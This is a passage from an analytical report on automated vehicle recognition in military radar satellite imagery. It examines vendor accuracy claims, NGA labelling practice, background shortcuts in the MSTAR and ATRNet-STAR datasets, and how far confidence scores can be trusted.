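Software also fills in a matrix on each product's label, showing whether a machine did the exploitation (getting information out of the image), the dissemination (sending the product out) or both. The distinction matters because a program that only forwards an analyst's report adds no recognition errors. When a program reads the image and a person forwards the result, the product resembles the 500 approved detections.

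As Whitworth described it, the label records who did the work. He mentioned no error rate and didn't say under what conditions the software had been tested. NGA declined to release the label's full text, so it may contain more. If it contains only what he mentioned, a commander who received a report of "12 tanks" would know to be careful but not how careful. The software might identify nineteen tanks in twenty correctly, or three in five. Its testers might never have tried it on woodland, or on images taken from such a steep angle. Without an error rate, commanders could ignore accurate reports or trust inaccurate ones.

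NGA has started to collect some of the missing information. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) described a pilot scheme for accrediting recognition models, with criteria for a "model card", a document that typically sets out what a model is for and how it performed in tests. The agency announced the pilot in August 2024 and had accredited two models by May 2025. Whitworth also praised GAMBLER, a field system that lets troops train a new recognition model in hours or days instead of months. Accreditation would have to become much faster to keep up with models produced at that rate.

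GAMBLER also sends its detections to handheld devices, for users from the brigade commander down to platoon members. The detections appear as symbols on a small map, which leaves little room for a matrix, and a border is better suited to a finished page. Most soldiers in a platoon could not check the radar image behind a symbol even if they had it.

Whitworth told Breaking Defense's audience that a human may need to double-check in some situations, and gave targeting, warning and safety of navigation as examples. In the keynote two weeks earlier, he had named warning, targeting and safety as the core of what NGA does, so this exception to machines working alone, taken literally, covers most of the agency's important work.

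### The case for automation

The main argument is the volume of data. NGA expects its data could triple within five to ten years, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Checking one million of them for ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour shifts, so cueing does not solve the problem because there are too many cues to check.

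Radar images add to the load because they take so long to read. XYZ's *Polish eyes in the sky*, a profile of the Kraków software company SATIM, reports that an experienced analyst needs from several dozen minutes to more than a dozen hours for one image. Jacek Strzelczyk, SATIM's chief executive, expects Poland to receive several hundred images a day from its new satellites. Reading 300 images at two hours each would take 75 analysts working eight-hour days. Strzelczyk has a commercial interest here because SATIM sells software to do this work, and many images will not need a full reading. Even at half an hour each, though, 300 images would occupy about 19 analysts.

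Radar works at night and through cloud, so it gives analysts more usable images to read, which makes automation more attractive. XYZ reports that darkness or weather makes up to 80% of optical satellite images unreadable. At that rate, an analyst might have 20 images to read from every 100 optical images, compared with nearly 100 from every 100 radar images.

Speed is the argument NGA makes most often. Whitworth told the symposium that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using NGA's image-recognition programme Maven and a related data system, had matched or beaten the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. He gave no error rate for either group. The US Army also wants units to be able to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split that work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which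 is enough time to look at the image but not to read it the way XYZ describes.

Whitworth said that nothing in targeting matters more than telling combatants from non-combatants, then called the models' speed the best measure of the agency's year. The delay had fallen by 80% in a year. Faster results are useful when they are correct, but errors also arrive sooner, and the speed figure doesn't measure how many errors the models make.

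Supporters also value consistency. In its entry in Polish Defence Industry, a Polish government register, SATIM offers a single reporting standard for images from satellites, aircraft and drones. Two analysts may disagree about the same blurred vehicle, and one analyst may read it differently at the end of a night shift. Software applies the same rule every time, which makes it easier to compare this week's images with last week's. But it can also repeat the same mistake. If it tends to mistake a certain truck for a missile launcher, five reports of a launcher may be the same error repeated, although they look like independent confirmations. The same rule may also give a different answer if the vehicle has turned slightly between images.

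These arguments are strongest when nobody would otherwise read the image. An unreviewed list with some errors may well be better than nothing, particularly if its readers use it to decide where to look next. The arguments are weaker when an analyst was available and the list goes straight to someone choosing targets.

### What ICEYE and SATIM sell

In 2025 ICEYE and SATIM launched Detect & Classify, which combined ICEYE's images with SATIM's recognition software. ICEYE's current product of this kind is Object Detection & Identification. According to ICEYE's *Intelligence software*, the customer receives the radar image and a data file of the detected and classified objects in eight hours, or in three with faster delivery. The file is in GeoJSON, a common text format for map data that other programs can read directly.

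ICEYE suggests using the product to make an automated inventory of an air base before an operation, and lists this use under "order of battle", an account of a force's units, equipment, strength and location. ICEYE also advertises knowing what is on the ground "with certainty", which contradicts its claim that the software classifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles with better than 90% accuracy.

The product is for users "from experts to non-experts". *SATIM and ICEYE launch Detect & Classify*, the launch report in Intelligence Community News, mentions tactical teams that need to find and classify assets for targeting, and says results will arrive on the same timelines as the images. ICEYE refers to expert processing of its data in general, but it calls this product automated and markets it as a way to avoid the bottleneck of manual analysis. Checking the detections is therefore largely up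 to the customer. If the customer can't read radar images, the detections go unchecked and the file is machine-generated intelligence, whether or not it is labelled that way.

Software can also select where to take the next image. Microwave Journal's *ICEYE and SATIM Announce Detect and Classify Product* describes using the software on ICEYE's widest images, which cover up to 60,000 square kilometres, to find areas worth a closer look. Even one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres would produce 60 in an image of that size. If an analyst rules them out, either directly or using a sharper second image, they do little harm beyond wasting satellite time.

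SATIM's own figures are more detailed than ICEYE's. Its software is called OREC, and its entry in the exhibitor list for a defence fair, Targi Kielce's *SATIM MONITORING SATELITARNY SPÓŁKA Z OGRANICZONĄ ODPOWIEDZIALNOŚCIĄ* (2025), gives separate results for three categories:

| Category | Number of types | Detection | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 110 | 95% | 90% |
| Aircraft | 18 | Not given | 90% |
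| Vehicles | 9 | Not given | 83% |

Vehicles have the lowest accuracy, although the software chooses from only nine types. If 83% is the share of vehicles it classifies correctly, it assigns the wrong type to about one in six. The entry does not give the share of vehicles that the software detects, which a commander would need to know to use a count.

The advertised accuracy has also varied. An earlier ICEYE announcement said SATIM's software was "up to 90%" accurate, the Polish register lists "~90%", and ICEYE now advertises more than 90% for all three categories. The software may have improved, or the highest figure may be an average across the categories, including ships, on which the software does best. None of these descriptions gives the test sites, the viewing angles or the number of vehicles, so a buyer can't tell which explanation is right. Targi Kielce's entry calls OREC "battle-tested"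 on the basis of two military exercises. One of them, CWIX, is a NATO event that mainly tests whether different countries' systems can exchange data.

### The Polish and German contracts

Adamowski (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, that Poland's military had bought SATIM's software for automated analysis of satellite images. The tender also covered technical support and a radar data simulator, according to Muczyński (2026) in *SATIM dostarczy wojsku oprogramowanie do analizy zobrazowań satelitarnych SAR*. The contract is worth more than 15 million zlotys. The software's main user is ARGUS, the defence ministry agency that operates Poland's military radar satellites and whose analysts already work with OREC.

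Spider's Web's *Wojsko będzie widzieć przez chmury* (2026) explains that the software can direct analysts to places worth checking (cueing), produce alerts and reports, and pass its results to other computer systems. The same contract could therefore support both cueing and machine-generated intelligence, and ARGUS could move from one to the other by changing who receives the output first. Spider's Web adds that automatic identification can be wrong and its results need to be weighed against other information.

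On 25 November SATIM and the ministry signed a further agreement, under which SATIM will adapt its models to images from the Polish satellites. Zawiślińska (2026), in *Analitykom zdjęć satelitarnych skoczą przychody*, reports that SATIM will also help ARGUS's analysts develop their skills. ICEYE built Poland's four satellites, yet SATIM's profile for the DGI conference advertises software that handles images from ICEYE and other suppliers without adaptation for each source. The software may already work on the Polish images and work better after the changes. A buyer with different satellites should still test it on its own images before relying on the advertised accuracy.

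Germany's programme, SPOCK 1, gets its radar images from the joint venture Rheinmetall ICEYE Space Solutions. By October 2026 the venture had given the German armed forces (Bundeswehr) access to satellites, according to hartpunkt's *Rheinmetall ICEYE Space Solutions stellt Bundeswehr mit SPOCK 1 Zugriff auf SAR-Satelliten* (2026). SATIM supplies analysis software under a contract with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, announced in ASDNews' *Rheinmetall and SATIM Sign Technology Supply Agreement* (2025).

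Strzelczyk told XYZ that the German military already has the software, and that SATIM was the first bidder able to deliver a finished product for testing. The article gives no test results. The software reports each object's position and type, with a confidence level, and runs on the customer's side, so the German military controls who reviews the output. In several American programmes, SATIM is a subcontractor and does not learn exactly which data its software analyses, so it would have no direct way of knowing how often the software is wrong there.

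### Customers who retrain the software

In September 2026 SATIM introduced OREC Evolve, which lets customers retrain its models. Intelligence Online's *SATIM autorise les services à entraîner son IA d'imagerie satellitaire SAR* (2026) reports that intelligence services can use their own radar images for this without exposing them. WP Tech's *SATIM przyspiesza rozwój suwerennych zdolności AI w programach ISR* (2026), an article sponsored by SATIM, says the retraining runs on infrastructure the customer controls and makes the analysis more effective over time.

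A military has good reason to retrain SATIM itself. Its secret images may show vehicles that no commercial supplier has, and it can add a new enemy vehicle without revealing that it has seen one. But SATIM's published figures don't apply to the retrained model, which only the customer can measure. That is easy with its own vehicles, but with an enemy's it may have to rely on its analysts' judgement of what was there.

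If analysts create labels for retraining by approving 500 of the software's detections with one click, any log pile among them that the software mistook for a tank becomes a training example of a tank.

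## What a recognition accuracy figure measures

A recognition accuracy figure is the share of test images for which the software identified the right type. It depends on the images as much as on the software. One network that Shaya trained identified 97% of vehicles correctly in the places shown in its training images and 23% elsewhere. Most published figures for vehicles in radar images come from two public collections, so their meaning depends on what those collections contain and how they separate training images from test images.

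### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released MSTAR in the late 1990s. It shows ten vehicles: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. An aircraft imaged them at a resolution of 0.3 metres, each alone on grass and centred in its chip. In the standard test, a network trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is scored on chips taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test chips correctly. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on MSTAR.

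The training and test chips differ very little. The shadows at 17 degrees are only about an eighth shorter than those at 15. Most of the public images also come from the same location, so both sets show the same grass.

China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 civilian vehicle models, from small cars to buses and trucks, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The scenes were a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, but only 11 of the models appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image in two coordinate systems, and Shaya worked with the 97,375 distinct chips. The vehicles stood well apart, so the dataset can't show how software performs on a company of vehicles parked close together.

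ATRNet-STAR comes with several official ways of dividing the chips. For each, the table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network first trained on photographs, and of the foundation model SARATR-X.

| What differs | Training chips | Test chips | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 70% of all chips | The other 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Wavelength | 3.1 cm | 2.1 cm | 88.4% | 89.2% |
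| Polarisation | Horizontal | Other combinations | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Vehicle's heading | A 60° sector | The other 300° | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |

Changing the radar's wavelength costs about seven points. Changing the scene costs more than 75.

The random split is an easier test than it looks. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, producing four chips of the same vehicle on the same ground from the same pass. If the split drew chips one by one, the chance that none of the other three chips from a test chip's view landed in the training set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Roughly 97% of test chips would have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a network could score well by memorising the training chips.

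### Early warnings about the grass

According to Shaya's summary of two papers from 2004 and 2005, Rolf Schumacher and colleagues reported that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by using the clutter, which was identical in the training and test images, and warned against extrapolating such results to real conditions. NATO's own research groups included someone who knew about this problem, because Schumacher later helped to write *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008), a NATO report for which specialists from more than ten countries and organisations evaluated recognition algorithms on SAR images.

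Neural networks have the same problem. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a convolutional network on whole MSTAR chips and then blacked out parts of the test chips. They compare the risk with a known case in which a network could tell wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow. Shaya quotes their accuracy figures as 98% on whole chips, 27% with the vehicle blacked out and 33% with the clutter blacked out, so removing the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle.

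The 33% could mean that the network relied on the grass, or that it failed because it had never seen a vehicle surrounded by black. In an experiment also cited by Shaya, Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test chips with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%. Unfamiliar black pixels therefore probably don't explain the whole drop.

### Blanking out the vehicle

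Shaya removed the ambiguity by training a separate network on each kind of input and testing it on chips masked in the same way. For a network trained only on backgrounds, test chips with the vehicle masked out match the training data, so its accuracy measures how much the background reveals about the vehicle's type.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
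| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Position of the mask only | – | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs, which typically differed by about one percentage point or less. The 90.8% is below the official 96.0% mainly because Shaya limited the training data to 800 chips per type.

In the MSTAR background test, Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 chip to zero, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network classified the missing vehicle correctly from that frame nearly three times in four. Zeroing a smaller square, 64 pixels on a side, left much more grass, but accuracy was still only 74.9%, so the useful information isn't concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch still reached 39.9% from a frame 8 pixels wide.

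The vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy and the grass alone for 73.3%, so either cue is enough to classify most of the test chips. A network trained on whole chips can use one, the other or a mixture, and all of these could produce 99.1%. The 73.3% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the usual score comes from grass.

It is unclear why the grass differs from one vehicle to the next in MSTAR, because the collection details that might explain it aren't public. The ATRNet-STAR team moved its vehicles only occasionally because moving them took time and money. Each vehicle model therefore stood on a limited number of patches of ground, which probably explains the difference in that dataset. The random split puts pictures of the same patches in both the training and test sets.

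The mask itself can reveal information about the vehicle. If larger vehicles had larger masks, the network could infer a vehicle's size from its mask, so Shaya used a square of the same size for every chip in a test. The square's position could also reveal information on ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles sit off-centre. A network given only the square's position reached 5.2% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing but far below 63.3%.

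A fixed square also probably leaves the end of the vehicle's shadow in some "background" chips, a weakness Shaya doesn't discuss. On ATRNet-STAR the square is 80 pixels wide, so it reaches about 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre if the pixels match the radar's resolution. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow 5.6 metres long, starting from its far side. But the shadow is probably not the main cue, because a car casts much the same shadow on new ground, where recognition from these chips mostly fails.

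### Moving to new ground

Shaya repeated the test with the official scene split, training on sandstone and bare soil and testing in the city, the factory and the woodland:

| What the network saw | Unused chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background slightly improves accuracy in the training scenes but reduces it in new ones, where the network scores eight points higher without it. Removing the background helps in all three new scenes. It also brings an unmodified network close to the best official result from ordinary brightness images, HDANet's 33.6%. HDANet also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

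The background shortcut explains only a small part of the failure. Whole-chip accuracy drops by 74 points, and hiding the background recovers eight of them. The vehicle-only network sees no background outside its square, yet its accuracy still drops by 64 points. Masking the background cannot remove shadow or layover from buildings and trees that falls on the vehicle itself. The training set may also be too small, since the test set is four times its size.

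The official split changes the spacing of vehicle headings as well as the scene. The drone imaged vehicles on sandstone and bare soil at headings 30 degrees apart, but vehicles in the city at headings 5 degrees apart, so many city chips show a heading missing from the training data. The factory chips have the same 30-degree spacing as the training chips, yet accuracy was only 23.9% there, compared with 22.2% in the city. Heading is therefore probably a minor cause of the low accuracy, unless the factory headings happened to fall between the training ones.

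Woodland gave some of the worst official results. SARATR-X named 2.7% of the vehicles there correctly, ConvNeXt 4.2% and HDANet 27.6%, while picking one of the 40 names at random would give 2.5%. Shaya's ConvNeXt reached 20.0% in the same woodland, nearly five times the official figure for a network of the same family, so training matters a great deal here. It still got four out of five vehicles wrong, and a report of "12 tanks" in a wood would depend on recognition in this kind of terrain.

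Pretraining SARATR-X on radar images did not stop it from using the background. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's random split, about six and four points above ConvNeXt, and it scored higher in every run. On whole chips, the two networks were level on MSTAR and half a point apart on ATRNet-STAR, so the usual test doesn't reveal that SARATR-X uses the background more readily. Its pretraining included MSTAR's training images, which may have helped on MSTAR but can't explain its lead on ATRNet-STAR, which was released later. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that predicting hidden patches of an image teaches a network a lot about terrain.

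In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole chips and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Shaya's ConvNeXt beat it on both, but SARATR-X is ahead in the official results, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better. Shaya also tested only one radar foundation model with one training recipe, and another recipe might narrow the gap.

### Moving to a new angle

Shaya's second experiment measured the cost of a change in depression angle. Adding images from a second angle normally adds data too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. Shaya therefore gave every network 230 chips per vehicle type and divided them equally among whichever angles it trained on. There were 14 combinations of training angles, and each network faced every angle it had not seen. These are the results for networks that trained at a single angle, with the figures for the training angle itself in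 brackets:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Across all combinations, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya describes this as a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees. The drop over the first 15 degrees was larger, about 30 points, although the bracketed figures are somewhat inflated because those chips closely resemble the training chips.

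Accuracy also varied widely around the averages. With a 15-degree change in depression angle, it was 71.0% going from 30 to 45 degrees but only 41.6% going from 45 to 60. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadows, layover and the brightest points change fastest at steep angles. Those angles matter most to buyers of satellite images, which can be taken at depression angles of about 60 degrees.

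Adding a second training angle didn't help. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0% on vehicles seen at 45 degrees. Adding images taken at 60 degrees, so that the training angles lay on both sides of 45, gave 71.3%. Adding images taken at 15 degrees instead lowered the score to 63.9%, because half the training images then came from an angle further from 45 degrees.

This holds for 230 chips per type, and Shaya didn't test larger amounts. The official results allow a rough check, because ConvNeXt was trained on about 609 chips per type at 15 degrees. It reached 63.2% at 30 degrees, nearly nine points more than Shaya's network, and 45.1% at 45 degrees, four points more. At 60 degrees it reached 21.3%, about a point less. The test chips and training recipes differ somewhat, but more images from the wrong angle seem to help at nearby angles and not at distant ones.

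The experiment doesn't show what happens at gaps of less than 15 degrees, and the standard MSTAR test has a gap of only two. Its percentages also don't apply directly to tanks, because choosing among 40 civilian models, some of them very similar, is harder than choosing among ten military vehicles. The effect should still go in the same direction, since it comes from the geometry. If software is trained on MSTAR's shallow-angle images and then given a satellite image taken at 60 degrees, the gap is 43 degrees, close to the worst case in the table.

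### Comparing published scores

*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 116 foundation models relevant to radar images. It reports no new performance tests, partly because several important models are closed and outsiders can't run them. Of the eight vision-language models built specifically for radar images, nothing has been released for three, and only the source code has been released for a fourth. A language model proposed most of the ratings from each model's own publications, and human reviewers made the final decision.

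A survey of existing benchmarks found two problems that affect any accuracy figure. Public radar datasets are so few that the same ones supply both training images and benchmark test images. A high score may therefore mean that the model was trained on the test images. Benchmarks also give conflicting results. At describing radar images without special training, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores clearly higher than LLaVA1.5-7B on one benchmark but lower on several measures on another.

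Chen and colleagues judge the evidence for a model's performance by the number of tasks, the strength of the comparisons, how easily others can repeat the experiments, and how well the model copes with little or no extra training. Their criteria do not include a background-only test, so SARATR-X's rating of four out of five for performance on radar tasks does not take into account its reliance on the background. Some of the raters also helped to build SARATR-X, so the rating is less independent than it might appear.

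### From 99% to trust in the field

The step from "it scores 99%" to "it can be trusted in the field" needs several premises:

1. **The software named 99% of the test chips correctly.** For MSTAR this is true, and other researchers can repeat it.
2. **It did so by recognising the vehicle.** The score can't establish this, because a network that never sees the vehicle gets 73.3%.
3. **The ground in the field resembles the ground in the test.** MSTAR's test is mostly one grassy site. When the ground changed in ATRNet-STAR, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%.
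4. **The radar looks down at a similar angle.** MSTAR tests a difference of two degrees, and a difference of 15 left an average of 57% on ATRNet-STAR.
5. **Every vehicle is of a type the software knows.** All the right answers in the MSTAR test are on the software's list of ten. An enemy's vehicles may not be, and in a third experiment Shaya found that gaps in the reference library make errors more likely.
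6. **Each chip shows one vehicle, neatly centred.** In the field the chips come from a detector, which also cuts out log piles, sheds and pairs of trucks parked side by side.

The 99% figure supports only the first of these. The others may be true of a particular system, but showing that requires other evidence.

People who build or buy such systems can reasonably reply that armed forces have private images and don't depend on a public collection from the 1990s. Armed forces also know the geometry of every image they take and can retrain the software when conditions change.

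The United States never released all of the MSTAR images, and SATIM sells a version of its software that intelligence services can retrain on their own secret images. Such private images could cover more types, angles and kinds of ground than any public set, but they can contain the same shortcut. If an army's only images of a captured tank come from one test range, a network can learn to recognize the range instead of the tank, and testing it on more images from that range will not reveal the problem.

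Known geometry is useful too, and Shaya accepts that fielded systems usually have it. Knowing that an image was taken at 60 degrees doesn't supply reference images from that angle, but it does let software detect when the library has none close to it. Shaya proposes calculating, for each candidate type, the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the library, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule doesn't require a better network, but it can't be applied to machine-generated intelligence that is issued without an analyst.

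Retraining is probably the strongest part of the reply, because a network trained on the new ground is no longer working in an unfamiliar scene. But retraining requires correctly labelled images of the right vehicles on that ground, which are hard to get when the vehicles belong to an enemy. It can also restore the score while the network still relies on the background. Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on, and a network given only the background scored 75.6% in those same scenes. An army that retrains for one valley and tests in that valley would get a reassuring score, and might not discover the problem until it used the network in another valley.

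Public evidence for the reply mostly covers what the systems can do, and much less how well they do it. SATIM and NGA both let users train models themselves, but SATIM and ICEYE advertise accuracy figures without giving the test conditions. Shaya's experiments show which questions a single percentage leaves open, though they don't show that these products fail, because Shaya tested none of them. The sellers could answer those questions without revealing any secret images.

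### What an accuracy claim should state

A useful accuracy claim includes the vehicle types, the ground used for training and for testing, and the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It also includes the accuracy from the background alone and from the vehicle alone, the size of the mask, and the accuracy expected from guessing. If the vehicles aren't centred, it includes the accuracy from the mask's position alone. Results at a new angle also need a note on whether the amount of training data stayed the same. The two masking controls require only two extra training runs for each setting.

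Two of Shaya's results look like this when written out in full:

| | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, scene split |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types | 10 military | 40 civilian |
| Training ground | Grass | Sandstone, bare soil |
| Test ground | Mostly the same grass | City, factory, woodland |
| Gap to nearest training angle | 2° | 0° |
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% (96-pixel mask) | 6.9% (80-pixel mask) |
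| Vehicle only | 98.5% (64-pixel square) | 30.8% (80-pixel square) |
| Mask position only | Not needed (centred) | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

A buyer often can't retrain a supplier's network and so can't run the masking controls. The buyer can still park a few known vehicles on ground that the supplier has never seen, image them from the satellite that will be used in operation, and count how many the software identifies correctly. The buyer can then remove the vehicles and image the same ground again. If the software still reports vehicles there, it has been using the ground to identify them.

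## Unknown vehicles, decoys and the confidence score

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each name it reports, so an entry might read "T-72, 0.97". Such reports may be right 97 times out of 100, as many readers will assume, when the vehicles and places are like those used to test the software. They can be right far less often when the vehicle is missing from the reference library, or when somebody has built an object to look like a T-72.

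### How the score is computed

The softmax formula turns the network's raw scores, one score z for each vehicle type, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The software names the type with the largest p and reports that p as its confidence. It has to choose a listed type unless the designers add a "none of these" answer. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the standard training method, which assumes that every object belongs to a known type.

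Software can give a high confidence score to an object that belongs to none of the types it knows. Suppose it measures only length and knows three types: a light truck (5 metres on average), a tank (7 metres) and a rocket launcher (9 metres). Measured lengths vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the types are equally common and the lengths follow a normal distribution, the correct raw score for each type, given an object of length x, is −(x − average)²/2.

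| | Light truck | Tank | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launcher, 9 m: raw score | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| Real launcher, 9 m: softmax | 0.03% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Shed, 14 m: raw score | −40.5 | −24.5 | −12.5 |
| Shed, 14 m: softmax | 0% | 0.0006% | 99.9994% |

The shed gets a higher confidence score than the real launcher. "Launcher" fits the shed badly, with a raw score of −12.5, but the other two types fit even worse, so "launcher" would be almost certain if the object had to be one of the three. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the confidence score does not reflect how badly "launcher" fits. Real networks use many learned measurements instead of one length, but they apply the same formula.

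### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) notes that only a low measured calibration error justifies treating the scores as probabilities.

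To measure that error, testers sort the answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) measured calibration on MSTAR, using test images from depression angles absent from the training set. One simple network named 97.9% of the vehicles correctly, with a calibration error of 0.011. A second network was nearly perfect on its training and validation images but named only 76.4% of the test vehicles correctly, with a calibration error of 0.183. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence score was about 0.95. One training round earlier, it had named 93.3% of the same test vehicles correctly. Its developers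 would have had no warning of the drop, because they could see only the validation results.

A low average can also hide a large error in a small group of answers. In the first network's worst bin, score and accuracy differed by 66 points. The low average means that bin held at most about 1.6% of the answers, but the scores would have been useless to an analyst who looked only at those.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number T chosen on validation images. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the second network's calibration error only from 0.183 to 0.169, and it doubled the first network's error to 0.021. The first network had classified every validation image correctly, so raising its confidence always improved the result on those images, and the procedure lowered T to 0.03. This made every lead about 32 times larger.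 With two types, a lead of 0.1 gives a confidence of 52% before this change and 96% after it. Lee and Kim's own method, which also uses the network's inner layers, cut the second network's error to 0.085.

Calibration also depends on the mix of vehicles. Suppose software labels 9% of tanks and 1% of trucks "tank, 0.9". On a test range with 1,000 of each, 90 tanks and 10 trucks get this label, so the score is calibrated. In a valley with 100 tanks and 1,000 trucks, 9 tanks and 10 trucks get it, so the label is right only 47% of the time, even though the software and the look of the vehicles have not changed.

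Confidence scores become even less reliable on terrain that is new to the model. The average of calibrated scores equals the accuracy, so when accuracy fell by 74 points in Shaya's scene test, the average score would have had to fall by the same amount to stay calibrated. Calibration can also differ within one dataset. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combines radar and optical images, found that several models tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas.

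### When the library has gaps

An army's library may well hold images of most vehicles at a given depression angle but lack a few. Shaya simulated this with the 40 civilian types in ATRNet-STAR. Thirty types had 115 training chips at the test angle and 115 at a second angle. The other ten had all 230 of their chips at the second angle. Shaya ran this with four different groups of ten, so that each type lacked training chips at the test angle once.

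| Angle of the missing types' images | Test angle | Missing types named correctly | The same, if no type has images at the test angle | Library types named correctly | Missing types given a library type's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 68.6% | 71.0% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 28.7% | 41.0% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 9.0% | 22.4% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding training images of other vehicles at the test angle made the vehicles missing at that angle harder to recognise. With a gap of 15 degrees the loss was small, but at 45 degrees accuracy fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in the worst run to 2.7%. According to Shaya, the network learns to use the angle itself as a clue. Every 60-degree training chip showed one of the 30 library types, so a chip that looks like a 60-degree image seems to rule out the other ten.

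At the 45-degree gap, the network misidentified 91% of the missing vehicles, labeling about 98% of those as library types. If the errors had been random, roughly three quarters would have received library labels.

A user who tested the software only on library types would find that it named 68.6% of vehicles correctly, and might accept that. Suppose an area held ten vehicles of each of the 40 types, and the software almost never used the names of types missing from the library. It would name about 206 of the 300 library vehicles correctly and give library names to about 90 of the 100 others. About 53% of its library names would be correct, compared with 69% if the area held only library types.

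Shaya describes the result as a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. However, the experiment recorded only the names, not the confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether low scores would have revealed some of the errors.

As a remedy, Shaya proposes the referral rule, which sends an image to an analyst if the library has no images of a candidate type from a similar angle. Shaya has not tested the rule or said how large a gap in angle should trigger a referral.

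The rule has to cover every vehicle type that might be in the area. If the software checks only the type it has named, the rule fails in Shaya's own experiment, because the library has 60-degree images of the wrongly named type and the gap is therefore zero. But if the library lacked 60-degree images of even one plausible type, the software would send every object in a 60-degree image to the analyst. Knowing which vehicles the enemy owns would shorten the list of candidates, and where no analyst is available, the software could report "vehicle" without a type. The rule also can't deal with a vehicle that nobody thought to list.

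### Teaching software to answer "unknown"

The simplest method labels an object "unknown" if its highest softmax score falls below a set threshold. This would not catch the shed, which would pass any threshold that the real launcher passed.

Researchers often compare such methods using a measure called AUROC. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes it as the probability that a known object gets a higher familiarity score than an unknown one. A method that guesses at random would score 50%.

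In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on radar images of two ship types and compared several methods for detecting that a third type was unfamiliar. The distance method takes the numbers the network produces for an image and measures how far they are from the average for the nearest known type. Another method makes ten predictions, switching off random parts of the classifier each time, and measures how much the answer varies. The table gives the AUROC of the best of six models in each case.

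| Unknown ship | Image resolution | Softmax score | Distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 1.5 m | 62.9% | 59.6% | 51.7% |
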